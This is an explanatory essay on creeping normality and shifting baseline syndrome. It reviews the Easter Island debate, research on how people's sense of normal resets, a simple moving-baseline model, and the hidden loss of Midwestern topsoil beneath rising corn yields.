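# Creeping Normality: Why Societies Miss Slow Structural Change and How It Could Be Detected

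## What creeping normality means and how the idea arose

Creeping normality is the acceptance of a large change because it happens in small steps that each look ordinary. People who would resist a loss that came in a single year may accept the same loss when it takes fifty. Most discussions of the idea go back to the American geographer Jared Diamond, who told its best-known story in a magazine article about Easter Island, *Easter's End* (1995), and developed it in the book *Collapse* (2005). Diamond wrote "creeping normalcy" and credited the phrase to politicians. His examples included the climate, schools and traffic congestion.

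Diamond wanted to explain how societies could destroy the resources they depended on, which other scholars found hard to believe. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter, whom *Collapse* quotes at length, doubted that ancient states fell because they had run down their resources. These states had administrators, good information and the power to move labor around, so Tainter thought it strange to suppose that they watched their resource base decay without acting. Diamond's undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, had the same trouble with Easter Island. They wondered how people could cut down every tree they depended on, and what the islander who felled the last palm said while doing it. Creeping normality offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have been stupid. On this account, the cutting never looked like a disaster in any single year.

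### How a slow change escapes notice

The baseline is the past state or path that people judge the present against. The trend is the lasting direction of a measure, and noise is the short-term fluctuation around it. Compounding is growth or decline in proportion to the current level, so small yearly changes multiply.

Take a fishery whose catch shrinks by 1% a year. After ten years about 90% of the original catch remains, and after fifty years 0.99^50, or about 60%. Weather and luck also push each year's catch above or below that path, typically by 5% (one standard deviation). If those swings are independent from year to year, the catch will still beat the previous year's about 44 times in 100, and a fisherman who has just had two good seasons has some reason to think that things are fine. Whether he sees the loss depends on his baseline. Against the average of the last three years the catch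 is down about 2%, well inside the noise. Against the catch of fifty years ago it is down about 40%. (Statistical formulas give the number of years of records that it takes to tell such a trend from noise.)

Diamond's example was global warming. Summer temperatures vary by several degrees from year to year, while the average rise he gave in *Collapse* was 0.01 degree a year. He thought this was why many climatologists had taken so long to accept that the rise was real. He considered slow trends hidden by wide fluctuations perhaps the most common reason societies fail to perceive a problem. He added that because each year is only slightly worse than the last, people's idea of a normal year gradually worsens too, and it may take decades before someone realizes how much better things used to be.

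Diamond used the term "landscape amnesia" for a closely related phenomenon, in which people forget how different the land around them looked fifty years ago. As a teenager he spent the summers of 1953 and 1956 in Montana's Big Hole Basin, and he remembered a band of white snow on the surrounding mountains even in midsummer. When he returned in 1998 the band was almost gone, and in 2001 and 2003 it melted completely. His friends who lived there were less aware of the change. They had been comparing each summer with the few before it, whereas Diamond, who had been away for 42 years, was still comparing with the 1950s. The story illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it, because it compares one man's memory of two summers with a handful of later ones, and noise can easily distort such a comparison. Whether people's sense of normal really resets in this way is a question for experiments.

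### Failing to perceive, accepting, and failing to act

Creeping normality is one part of a larger scheme for explaining bad group decisions. Diamond (2003) set out the scheme in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, a prize lecture that became a chapter of the book. He divided such decisions into four stages, though he admitted that the boundaries between them were fuzzy. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail even to try to solve it after perceiving it, or try to solve it and fail.

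Diamond places slow trends in the stage of perception, along with causes that nobody can see, such as soil nutrients before chemists could measure them, and managers who live too far away to notice a problem. But he thought the most frequent failure was the failure to try. Often a few people gain a great deal from a harmful practice while everyone else loses only a little, so those who gain lobby to keep it and the rest don't bother to oppose them. Until 1971, for instance, no Montana law made mining companies clean up after closing a mine, and they left copper, arsenic and acid leaking into the rivers. This could happen even if everyone noticed the damage, so by Diamond's own account, unnoticed slow change is not the main reason societies go wrong.

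His scheme does run two things together. A resident of the Big Hole who has no idea that the snow is shrinking differs from one who has seen the old photographs, agrees that there was more snow, and thinks little of it. So it helps to keep three failures apart:

- People do not perceive the change.
- People perceive the change and accept it.
- People perceive the change, think it bad, and do not act.

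Creeping normality covers changes that people do not notice because each step is small, and changes that they accept because their baseline has shifted. It does not cover an informed choice, such as when a village clears a forest knowing what it is giving up because it prefers fields, and that choice may be a good one. It also does not cover the mines, where the companies understood their position very well. Better measurement helps people who cannot see a trend, and a fixed baseline helps people whose standards have drifted, but neither does much about a company that profits from the damage.

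### The last palm tree

Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, lies about 3,700 km west of South America. When the Dutch explorer Jacob Roggeveen reached it in 1722, he found grassland with no tree over ten feet high. He also found giant stone statues that the islanders seemed to lack the timber and rope to move. Pollen from the island's sediments later showed that a forest, mostly of palms, had stood there for at least 30,000 years before people came.

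In Diamond's 1995 account, the settlers grew to 7,000 or even 20,000 people and cut the forest for gardens, fuel, canoes and the transport of statues faster than it could grow back. Without big canoes they could no longer hunt porpoises. The soil eroded, crops shrank, and war and cannibalism followed, until the population fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its peak. Diamond suspected that nobody noticed the loss of the last palm, because each year people cleared some woods in one place while trees grew back on an abandoned garden in another. Only old people could remember a tall forest, and their children could not picture it. By the time someone felled the last fruit-bearing palm, palms had long since stopped mattering to the economy, and only saplings remained to clear. *Collapse* contrasts this with Japan under the early Tokugawa shoguns, where deforestation spread so fast that the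 rulers could recognize it and act.

The same article gives another explanation that is hard to reconcile with this one. Diamond supposed that any islander who warned about the forest would have been overruled by the carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs whose jobs depended on cutting it. In that case, people heard the warning but didn't act on it. He offered no testimony from the islanders for either explanation.

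Scholars have since disputed the story's ending. Kloor, in *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable*, recounts that the archaeologist Terry Hunt published one of the first major challenges in 2006. The most direct test came from genetics. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains collectors had taken to a Paris museum in 1877 and 1935. These people lived after the supposed collapse of the 1600s but were probably born before the disasters of the 1860s, so their DNA should show the effects of the collapse, if it happened, but not of the later disasters. When a population shrinks, the survivors' descendants have fewer distinct ancestors, which changes how genetic variants occur together along the chromosomes. The researchers used that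 pattern to estimate the relative size of the breeding population over the previous 100 generations.

The estimate is lowest about 28 generations, or roughly 800 years, before the 15 were born, which fits the arrival of a small founding group. It then rises steadily. The researchers also simulated many possible histories, some with a second crash in the 1600s, and compared the genomes each would produce with the real ones. Histories without a second crash fitted best, and those in which only 10% to 50% of the people survived did not fit. The population grew slowly, by less than 0.3% a year, though even 0.3% compounds to about a fourfold increase between 1250 and 1722. Growth continued until the 1860s, when the population collapsed suddenly from outside causes. Peruvian slave raiders carried off a third of the population, and smallpox then reduced the islanders to an estimated 110.

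The method estimates relative population sizes, not head counts. Its evidence is strongest against a loss of half the population or more, so it might miss a smaller decline. Phillip Wilcox, a geneticist at the University of Otago, also objected in Scimex's *No genomic evidence for 17th century 'ecocide' on Rapa Nui* that the team had not used the islanders' oral histories. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, a 2021 study, compared four models of the island's population with its radiocarbon dates. The researchers could not tell the models apart, perhaps because they had few dates, because climate and forest loss had little effect on the population, or both. Yet none of the fitted versions supported a collapse before Europeans came.

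The deforestation is another matter. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues state that their data cannot measure what people did to the island's ecology, and nobody in this dispute denies that the forest disappeared. They disagree about why. Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, blame rats that arrived with the settlers, acting together with human clearing: in their model, rats that ate 95% of the palm seeds would have stopped the forest from renewing itself. An estimated 15 million palms grew on the island before settlement, and a single pair of rats could have had more than 11 million descendants in under fifty years, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025). (Diamond had mentioned the rats in 1995. Every preserved palm nut from the island's caves bore their tooth marks. He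 gave the axe the larger part.)

Drought may have added to the strain on the islanders. According to the lead researcher's account in Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025), it began around 1550, and rainfall stayed some 600 to 800 mm a year below its earlier level for more than a century. The researchers present the drought as context and do not claim that deforestation was unimportant.

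If the rats did most of the damage, the loss was harder to notice than Diamond imagined, because grown palms could have stood for years with no young ones to replace them. And if the population kept growing as the trees disappeared, some islanders may have noticed the change and thought the gardens were worth losing the trees, though we can't tell from the genomes whether they did.

The other standard example of creeping normality is the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. According to Baird (2012), *Why can you boil a frog without it jumping out to safety*, real frogs try to jump out once the water is uncomfortably hot, however slowly it warms.

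### Four tests, and the problem of hindsight

Bad illustrations do not make the idea false. They do suggest asking more of a case before giving it the name. Four tests seem reasonable:

1. The total change was large.
2. Each year's change was small beside the normal fluctuation.
3. The means of knowing existed. Records, measurements or living memory could have revealed the change to someone who looked.
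4. The record shows that people misjudged it. Surveys, letters, forecasts or official reports from the time treat the change as smaller or more ordinary than it was.

The requirement that people could have known rules out plain ignorance. For example, the first colonists of Australia saw lush vegetation and had no way to know that rain had already washed most of the nutrients from the soils they farmed. The requirement of a record is the hardest to meet, and it separates creeping normality from an informed choice or a refusal to act.

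Rapa Nui is a weak example of creeping normality. The deforestation was certainly large, and it is a fair guess that each year's clearing was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but nobody has yearly counts of the trees. Old people's memories might also have given the islanders a baseline. Diamond could only guess what the islanders thought about their forest, so the case that made the idea famous does not show that creeping normality occurred there.

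Evidence from the time matters because hindsight can make almost any decline look like creeping normality. Someone who knows where a decline ended can draw a straight line from the highest point to the lowest, leaving out the good years people had in between. The decline then looks smooth and obvious, and everyone who didn't remark on it seems to have missed it. Diamond made allowance for hindsight in another case. In *Collapse*, he wrote that releasing rabbits and foxes in Australia now seems incredibly stupid, but that the colonists had no experience of what imported animals could do.

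Selecting cases by their outcome makes the problem worse. Suppose many measures have no trend, but each moves up or down at random by about 5% a year and keeps whatever it has gained or lost. After fifty years, roughly 8 in every 100 will have fallen by 40% or more, at least as far as the fishery with its steady 1% loss. A historian who collects only those will appear to have found many slow declines that nobody remarked on, even though none had an underlying trend. Short records carry a similar risk. Over 12 years at one South Carolina pond, ecologists saw the numbers of four amphibian species swing widely, partly with the amount and timing of rain. UGA Research Magazine reported that they warned against inferring a human-caused decline from such figures too quickly.

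European visitors to Rapa Nui in the 1700s put the population at between 1,500 and 3,000. That is a collapse only if about 15,000 people had lived there earlier. Nobody counted that earlier population. Later writers inferred this baseline from evidence such as the number of statues and the density of archaeological sites. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues point out that a small founding group growing slowly for five centuries would also have reached about 3,000 people.

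## How people's sense of what is normal resets

The best-known account of how a baseline resets comes from fisheries science. In a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists judged losses against the fish populations it had found at the start of its career. The next generation started with fewer fish and took that smaller number as its baseline. Each generation could measure the decline in its own time correctly, and the profession could still lose sight of how many fish there had once been. This lowering of what people count as normal from one generation to the next is called shifting baseline syndrome.

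Pauly was writing about experts with data, so the syndrome doesn't require ignorance or carelessness. He thought part of the trouble was that his field made no use of old stories. In the 1920s, a colleague's grandfather was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. By 1995 the tuna had vanished from much of the North Sea region, and a scientist who began with modern catch figures would have had no reason to notice their absence. The Solutions Journal describes the same error in laws that require managers to rebuild a fish population to its level of, say, twenty years earlier, when it was already depleted compared with fifty years earlier.

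The scientists Pauly described lost information between one career and the next. Researchers call this generational amnesia, in which young people never saw the earlier state and nobody passes the knowledge on to them. In personal amnesia, people who did see the earlier state come to believe that things were always as they are now. Diamond's friends in the Big Hole Basin, who had lived through the loss of the snow, may have had a mild form of it. A young fisherman can learn the old baseline by asking an old one, unless the old fisherman has personal amnesia, in which case only a record will help.

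Jones and colleagues (2020) looked for both generational and personal amnesia among people in the United Kingdom by comparing their beliefs about bird numbers with recorded counts. Generational amnesia was common, but only a few participants showed personal amnesia, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020). Those few had a good idea of how numerous the birds were now but remembered no change. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely to know about the decline and to support conservation, though older people may favor conservation for other reasons.

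Baselines can also mislead people about recovery. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) examines a new district of Harbin, in northeastern China, where the number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. Someone who arrived in 2000 has seen the number nearly double, but for someone who fished there in the 1970s it is still down by about a fifth. Over the same period, a largely urban population replaced the rural one, and such migration can reset a community's baseline much faster than births and deaths do. The researchers surveyed 1,018 people and checked their answers against measurements. Contact with nature generally did not give people a better understanding of what had happened, though those who made longer visits or were interested in local nature tended to understand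 it better.

### How common the pattern is

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) is the widest survey of the evidence. It covers 73 studies that compared the environmental baselines of younger and older people, with 77 separate measures from 30 countries, on subjects ranging from fish catches and rainfall to forest cover and water quality. Sixty-four measures showed a clear difference between age groups, and in 55 of those, older people held the higher baseline. If age made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The pattern was strongest for the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish, where older people held the higher baseline in 22 of 23 measures. It was weaker for climate change, at 24 of 31.

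Soga and Gaston arrived at these figures by vote counting, in which each measure counts once, regardless of the size of the survey or of the gap between young and old. The count therefore indicates the direction of the effect but almost nothing about its size, which varied enormously among the few studies that reported it. In Alaska the share of people who thought their water had deteriorated was more than 70% lower among the young than among the old, while some studies elsewhere found almost no difference. If the 13 unclear or conflicting measures are kept in the count, older people held the higher baseline in 71% of the 77 measures.

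The studies were also of middling quality, averaging 2.0 out of 5. About 80% of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others who live directly off the land or sea and have unusual reasons to watch it. The pattern held in 12 of the 14 clear results from other groups, but 14 is a small number to generalize from. Fisheries researchers often set out to find an age effect, so those who found none may not have published.

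A harder problem is that some of the studies asked people how much had changed, not what they considered normal. A fisherman who has worked for fifty years will report more change than one who has worked for ten, even if both have perfect memories. The younger man has a lowered baseline only if he also considers the present state healthy. All the studies also compared different people at a single time rather than following the same people as they aged. Old people may misremember, and most of the studies had no historical records to check their memories against. Soga and Gaston doubt that this matters much, since the environment was deteriorating in almost all the places studied.

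Some researchers have looked for the syndrome and not found it. Da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, interviewed about 200 residents of two rural communities in northeastern Brazil, one beside a forest damaged by fire and logging and the other beside a protected forest. They asked whether each of ten native medicinal plants had become scarcer or more common since the residents' childhood. They expected young and old to disagree more beside the damaged forest, but perceptions were fairly stable across age groups. One possible reason is that older residents teach younger ones about the plants. Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, found no significant effect of experience on how British managers judged the current, maximum or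 target numbers of several species. They wrote that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. Perhaps these managers have better counts than the scientists Pauly described, and so rely less on what they saw at the start of their careers.

### When unusual weather stops being worth a remark

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found that people's baseline for normal temperatures shifts within a few years, rather than over the decades it takes one generation to replace another. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts that mentioned the weather and compared the temperature with the average for the same week in 1981–1990. Because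 some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since then, the researchers could compare how people reacted to the same unusual temperature when it was new and after they had experienced it for years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but they did so less as the weather became familiar. In the coldest quarter of the data, people posted no more than usual about weeks 3°C colder than in the 1980s once their county had had such weeks for more than five years in a row. Cold weather two to four years earlier did the most to cancel out the effect of current cold, but the influence extended from two to eight years back. Moore and colleagues conclude that people judge the weather against roughly that two-to-eight-year window.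 They based this estimate on the cold weeks because, although comments on humid heat faded even faster, that result came from a smaller sample and was less precise.

People might stop remarking on the weather because they have adapted to it, for example by buying better heating or changing their habits, so that it no longer troubles them. Or it may trouble them as much as ever but no longer surprise them, which Moore and colleagues call normalization. To tell these apart, the researchers used two standard word-based tools to score the emotional tone of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made the tone more negative. If people had adapted, this effect should have faded along with the comments. It persisted after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature, so the researchers infer that people's expectations had changed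 but their discomfort had not.

The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the study not finding that discomfort eased. A slight easing could be lost in a measure as noisy as the tone of Twitter posts, and Twitter users are not a cross-section of the country. People could also have adapted in ways that did not affect their mood, such as by protecting their health. Someone who no longer posts about a bitter March may still know that Marches used to be milder. The study measured whether people found the weather worth mentioning, and a decline in mentions is at least as consistent with people noticing and accepting a change as with their failing to notice it.

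### A simple model of a moving baseline

Some arithmetic makes it clearer how much a moving baseline can hide. The model here is only an illustration, since nobody's memory follows a formula this tidy. Let X be the thing people are judging, such as temperature, and B their baseline. Each year people compare the new value with the baseline they have brought from the year before, and the difference is the perceived gap, D. Then they move the baseline a fraction λ (lambda) of the way to the new value:

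D(t) = X(t) − B(t−1)

B(t) = B(t−1) + λ · D(t)

Suppose X changes by the same amount, g, every year. Next year's gap is then this year's gap, minus the part the baseline has made up, plus one more year of change:

D(t+1) = (1 − λ) · D(t) + g

The gap levels off at D = g/λ, where the baseline also moves by g each year. If λ is 0.2, people close a fifth of the gap every year, and the gap can never exceed five years' worth of change. The table compares this with a sudden change, in which the whole 50g arrives in the first year.

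| Year | Total change, steady trend | Perceived gap, steady trend | Perceived gap, sudden change of 50g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1g | 1.0g | 50.0g |
| 5 | 5g | 3.4g | 20.5g |
| 10 | 10g | 4.5g | 6.7g |
| 20 | 20g | 4.9g | 0.7g |
| 50 | 50g | 5.0g | 0.0g |

Both changes end in the same place, but the sudden one creates a gap of 50g at the start, while the slow one never creates a gap more than a tenth as large. In the fishery whose catch shrinks by 1% a year, a fisherman with λ = 0.2 will come to find each catch about 5% below his sense of normal, even after fifty years, when the catch is down by 40%. Since ordinary luck also moves the catch by about 5%, he could easily blame the whole shortfall on a poor season.

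In this model, people notice how fast something is changing but not how far it has changed. The gap between current conditions and what people consider normal widens only if the change speeds up, and people misjudge accelerating growth for other reasons too. The same holds for any baseline that is an average of past years. Under a steady trend, the gap equals the yearly change times the average age of those years. With Moore and colleagues' window, the gap is between two and eight years of change. They applied their estimated baseline to simulations of a high-emissions future and found that temperatures rose far above a fixed 1981–2010 baseline but stayed only slightly above the moving one. In about a quarter of years, the weather would seem cooler than normal. They warn that storms, droughts and fires may be harder to get used to than changes in average temperature.

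The same arithmetic applies to generational amnesia. Suppose everyone always judges change against the world as it was when they were 20, and adults are spread evenly between ages 20 and 80. The average adult then perceives thirty years of change, and the oldest perceive sixty. That is far more than five years, but the average never grows, because each year some of the oldest people die and new 20-year-olds arrive who perceive no change. Official baselines that agencies periodically update limit perceived change in a similar way.

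The model leaves out a good deal. Someone can hold two baselines at once, being used to the present while remembering the past clearly. The speed of adjustment surely differs between people and topics, and one vivid memory, such as the last winter the lake froze, may remain a person's baseline for life.

### Showing the same change as a yes or no

An undergraduate asked older residents of Princeton, New Jersey, about skating on a local lake and searched the town's newspaper archives. She found that skating there had declined starkly over a century. She and her colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether people would notice climate change more easily from a record of whether a lake froze than from a record of temperatures.

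Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested this in experiments with 799 participants. They described a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating. One group then saw a chart of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and another saw a chart showing only whether its lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two charts. People who saw the ice chart rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, while those who saw the temperatures rated it at 6.6, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. Records from five real lakes produced a similar difference. The overall effect was d = 0.40, or four tenths of a standard deviation, which means that a random person from the ice group would give a higher rating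 than a random person from the temperature group about 61 times in 100.

It is unclear whether the ice chart corrects a mistake or causes one. In a follow-up with 398 people, 73% of those who saw ice data reported a point at which the pattern shifted, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The ice group also agreed more closely on when the shift came. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's own account, calls this an illusion of sudden change. Gradual warming could produce such an illusion. Suppose a lake freezes in any winter colder than a certain temperature, and the average winter starts out one standard deviation below it. The lake will freeze in about 84 winters out of 100. If the average then rises gradually by two standard deviations, the lake will freeze in about 16. The chart will show mostly frozen winters early on and mostly unfrozen ones later, and people see a border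 somewhere in between.

Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." His claim has some support, since both charts are accurate and represent the same warming. But the ratings don't show which group judged the warming better, because nobody knows the correct score for "impact." People who saw only the ice chart thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures did, which hints at exaggeration. The idea of a sudden break could also do harm if it leads people to look for a sudden cause or suppose that the change is over.

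But people in Princeton cared about skating, and a chart of frozen winters shows the loss of skating directly. The binary chart seems good for showing that something has gone, but poor for showing how quickly. Printing the two charts side by side would probably fix most of this problem.

### Missing improvement and imagining decline

A moving baseline hides slow improvement as well as slow decline. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they began to show some participants fewer blue ones. Those participants started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while people who saw a constant mix did not change. This happened even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would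 become rarer, or paid them to be consistent. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began rejecting ambiguous ones. People working to reduce a problem might therefore fail to notice their progress, because they keep widening their definition of the problem.

When the researchers instead made blue dots more common, participants called fewer of the borderline ones blue. If people judge bad behavior the same way, they will stop counting the milder cases as the serious ones multiply, which would be creeping normality. Experiments on gradual misconduct test this more directly. However, participants widened their category of blue whether the blue dots became rare gradually or all at once. This fits the idea less well, because it means small steps are apparently not necessary for a standard to move.

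It is uncertain how far this effect extends outside the laboratory. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 138 German students, using short descriptions of behavior. The students widened their idea of mental illness as clear cases became rare, but the effect was small, and their study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people usually do the opposite in visual search tasks, becoming more reluctant to call something a target when targets are rare, and missing more of them.

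People can also believe in a decline that has not happened. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether people were becoming less moral. A majority said yes on 84% of the questions, and the share saying yes was no higher at the end of the period than at the start. The researchers also examined 107 questions about people's current behavior, such as whether they try to be helpful, that pollsters had asked at least twice over ten years or more. If morality had been falling for decades, these ratings should have fallen too, but they hardly changed. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people pay more attention to bad news in the present and remember more of the good from the past, so the past looks better even if nothing has changed. Their theory predicts that the illusion will weaken or disappear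 when people judge those they know well or times before their own birth, and further studies supported both predictions.

But a shifting baseline would produce the same flat ratings. If everyone slowly became ruder and everyone's expectations fell at the same pace, people would go on describing their neighbors as fairly polite. Questions about specific acts, such as giving blood, partly answer this objection. Blogger Scott Alexander's critique on Astral Codex Ten, *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, replies that most of the data on such acts cover only about 2000 to 2015. Alexander also found that the share of Americans who think most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% in some fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert had counted this change as negligible because the survey year explained only 0.8% of the variance in answers.

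Both descriptions of the trust question are correct. Americans disagree so much about trust in any one year that a steady fall of 15 points accounts for little of the variation between individuals. (With answers spread evenly over the period, the share is 0.15²/12 divided by 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.008.) So under Mastroianni and Gilbert's test, a country could lose a third of its trusting people without the change qualifying as noteworthy. Another blog post, *Bad to worse?* (Just the Social Facts, 2026), disputes their other main finding, that reports of moral decline held steady. It argues that Americans' assessments turned more negative in the 1960s.

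The best evidence for the illusion of moral decline comes from behavior, which doesn't depend on anyone's idea of politeness. The Harvard Gazette's *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023) reports that an analysis of 511 laboratory experiments run between 1961 and 2017 found that cooperation had risen by about 10%, although the researchers had expected a decline. Mastroianni and Gilbert offered people a bonus for guessing the change correctly, and participants guessed that cooperation had fallen by about 10 percentage points, according to PsyPost's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion* (2023). Laboratory games are a narrow sample of how people treat each other, but on this measure the public had the direction wrong.

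Alexander has another explanation for the surveys: people judge the present by the morals they grew up with. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage, and by those standards there has been a large decline. Like Pauly's older scientists, such a person forms a baseline in youth and keeps it for life. The change counts as a loss only to those who share the standard.

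In one of Mastroianni and Gilbert's studies, older people reported more moral decline than younger people did, but only because they were looking back over more years. The decline they perceived per year was the same. Older people also reported more change than younger people in Soga and Gaston's survey, so a gap between age groups is not enough on its own to establish that anything has declined. Researchers can often use old catch records to check whether fish have declined, but there are no comparable records of how often people helped their neighbors.

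## Soil loss: how rising harvests hid a shrinking resource

Farmers see their harvest every year, but they rarely see how much soil lies under it. Topsoil is the dark upper layer that holds much of the organic matter, nutrients and water that crops need. It is a stock, an amount that exists at a given time, while the harvest is a flow, an amount that a field yields per year. A flow can rise for decades while the stock beneath it shrinks, as long as something else compensates for the loss. On American farms, fertilizer, better seed and machinery did. Anyone with old enough records could have discovered the decline in the fishery with the shrinking catch, but a corn farmer with perfect records of his harvests would have found that they kept getting better.

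The depth of the soil follows a simple balance:

next year's depth = this year's depth − erosion + formation

If a field starts with 300 mm of topsoil and each year loses 2 mm more than it gains, the topsoil will last 150 years. The first year's loss is 0.67% of the topsoil, a layer about as thick as a nickel. The annual loss stays at 2 mm rather than compounding like the fishery's decline, so it takes a growing share of what is left, reaching 2% a year when 100 mm remain and 10% when 20 mm remain.

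These figures are close to the real ones for the American Midwest. At 20 sites in nine states, a team from the University of Massachusetts Amherst compared the height of plowed fields with that of the remnants of original prairie beside them. The fields were 0.37 m lower on average, according to Science News' *More than 57 billion tons of soil have eroded in the U.S. Midwest*. From this difference, the researchers calculated a loss of about 1.9 mm a year since farming began. Soil formation offsets little of that loss. The same group estimated from isotopes in prairie soils that the land eroded by about 0.04 mm a year before anyone farmed it, and a soil that keeps its depth over the long run must form about as fast as it erodes.

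### Finding the missing topsoil

The Corn Belt stretches roughly from Ohio to Nebraska and grows about three quarters of US corn. *The extent of soil loss across the US Corn Belt* (Thaler, Larsen and Yu, 2021) estimates that 35% (±11 percentage points) of the region's cultivated land has no topsoil left.

From the air in spring, Iowa's hilltops look pale and its hollows look dark. Organic carbon darkens soil, so a pale surface suggests that the plow is turning subsoil. *Remote Sensing Derived Topsoil and Agricultural Economic Losses, Midwestern USA* (2020) describes how researchers used this difference in color to estimate where topsoil was missing. The researchers picked 759 bare fields at 28 sites from satellite images and used government soil samples to tell which colors meant topsoil and which meant subsoil. They compared the colors with detailed elevation maps and found that subsoil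 showed mostly where the ground curved outward, as it does on a hilltop. Since elevation maps exist for the whole region, they could use the shape of the land to predict where topsoil was missing in fields whose soil they had never seen.

The bare fields cover 210 square kilometers, about 0.05% of the area to which the researchers applied the result, so the estimate depends heavily on this extrapolation. Michelle Wander, a soil scientist at the University of Illinois, objected in WUSF's *New Evidence Shows Fertile Soil Gone From Midwestern Farms* (2021) that the assumptions used to fill the gaps probably exaggerate the loss. She added that plowing may have mixed some topsoil into the layers below, making it look pale even though it was still there. Anna Cates, Minnesota's soil health specialist, thought the true figure might be 20% or 40% and that the difference didn't matter much. That range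 is similar to the researchers' own margin of error.

Thaler and his colleagues estimate that the loss of topsoil reduces the region's crop yields by about 6%, worth $2.8 billion a year. They took the yield penalty for badly eroded soil from research published in 1982 rather than measuring it in the fields. The estimate would be wrong if modern seed and fertilizer perform better or worse on subsoil than those of 1982 did. If the whole loss falls on the third of the land that has lost its topsoil, those acres yield about 17% less than they would with it.

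### Why official estimates missed the plow

In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture estimated that none of these same fields had lost all their topsoil, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nation's Corn Belt Has Lost a Third of Its Topsoil*. The department's surveyors examined small spots and assumed that each represented a wider area. A surveyor who digs at the foot of a hill finds plenty of topsoil and records the whole field as healthy.

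The department also relied on computer models to fill in the places that it could not sample, and these models calculated erosion by rain and wind but left out erosion by tillage. When a plow lifts soil on a slope, the soil lands a little farther downhill than uphill. The steeper the slope, the more soil moves. If z is the height of the ground, x the distance along it and K a number for how hard the farmer tills, then the amount of soil moving past any point is

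q = −K · dz/dx

The ground sinks wherever more soil leaves than arrives, which gives

dz/dt = K · d²z/dx²

On a straight slope the second derivative is zero, so each strip of ground gains as much soil from above as it loses below, and the soil keeps its depth. On a rounded hilltop the slope steepens in every direction away from the crest, so soil leaves and none arrives to replace it. In hollows the slope flattens, so more soil arrives than leaves. This is why the curvature of the land predicted soil color so well, and why the researchers attribute much of the damage to plowing. Running water causes most of its erosion farther downhill, where more of it has collected.

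Little of this soil leaves the field, so the average depth may hardly change even as the hilltops lose their topsoil. But Rick Cruse, an agronomist at Iowa State University, told KCUR (2022) that thinning soil on the slope reduces production far more than the extra soil at the bottom increases it, since the crops there already had enough.

The omission makes the official estimates much lower. Science News reported that the department's two main methods of estimating Midwestern erosion give about a third and an eighth of the rate that the prairie survey found. Michael Kucera, who looks after the department's erosion database, replied that much of the loss may date from the first decades after settlers broke the prairie. He may be partly right, since the survey measures only the total loss, not when it occurred. Jeffrey Kwang, who later modeled tillage across the region, told AGDAILY that fields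 now lose about 1 mm a year, roughly half the historical average.

Even the present rate of soil loss is disputed. Kwang's estimate equals about 11 metric tons per hectare a year. *Soil erosion and lateral carbon fluxes from corn stover-derived biofuel* (2025) uses a different model and gives 2.2 to 3.0 tons for ordinary Midwestern corn and soybean fields without conservation measures.

### A loss of 0.04% a year

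If the 6% loss of yield built up evenly over 150 years, it came to about 0.04% a year. According to Department of Agriculture crop statistics, the average American corn yield rose from about 25 bushels an acre in the 1930s to more than 170 in the early 2020s, or a little over 2% a year. In the drought of 2012, the average yield fell by about 16% from the year before. So in a typical year, progress in farming added about fifty times as much to yields as soil loss took away, and a drought like that of 2012 could reduce them by about four hundred times as much as a year of soil loss did.

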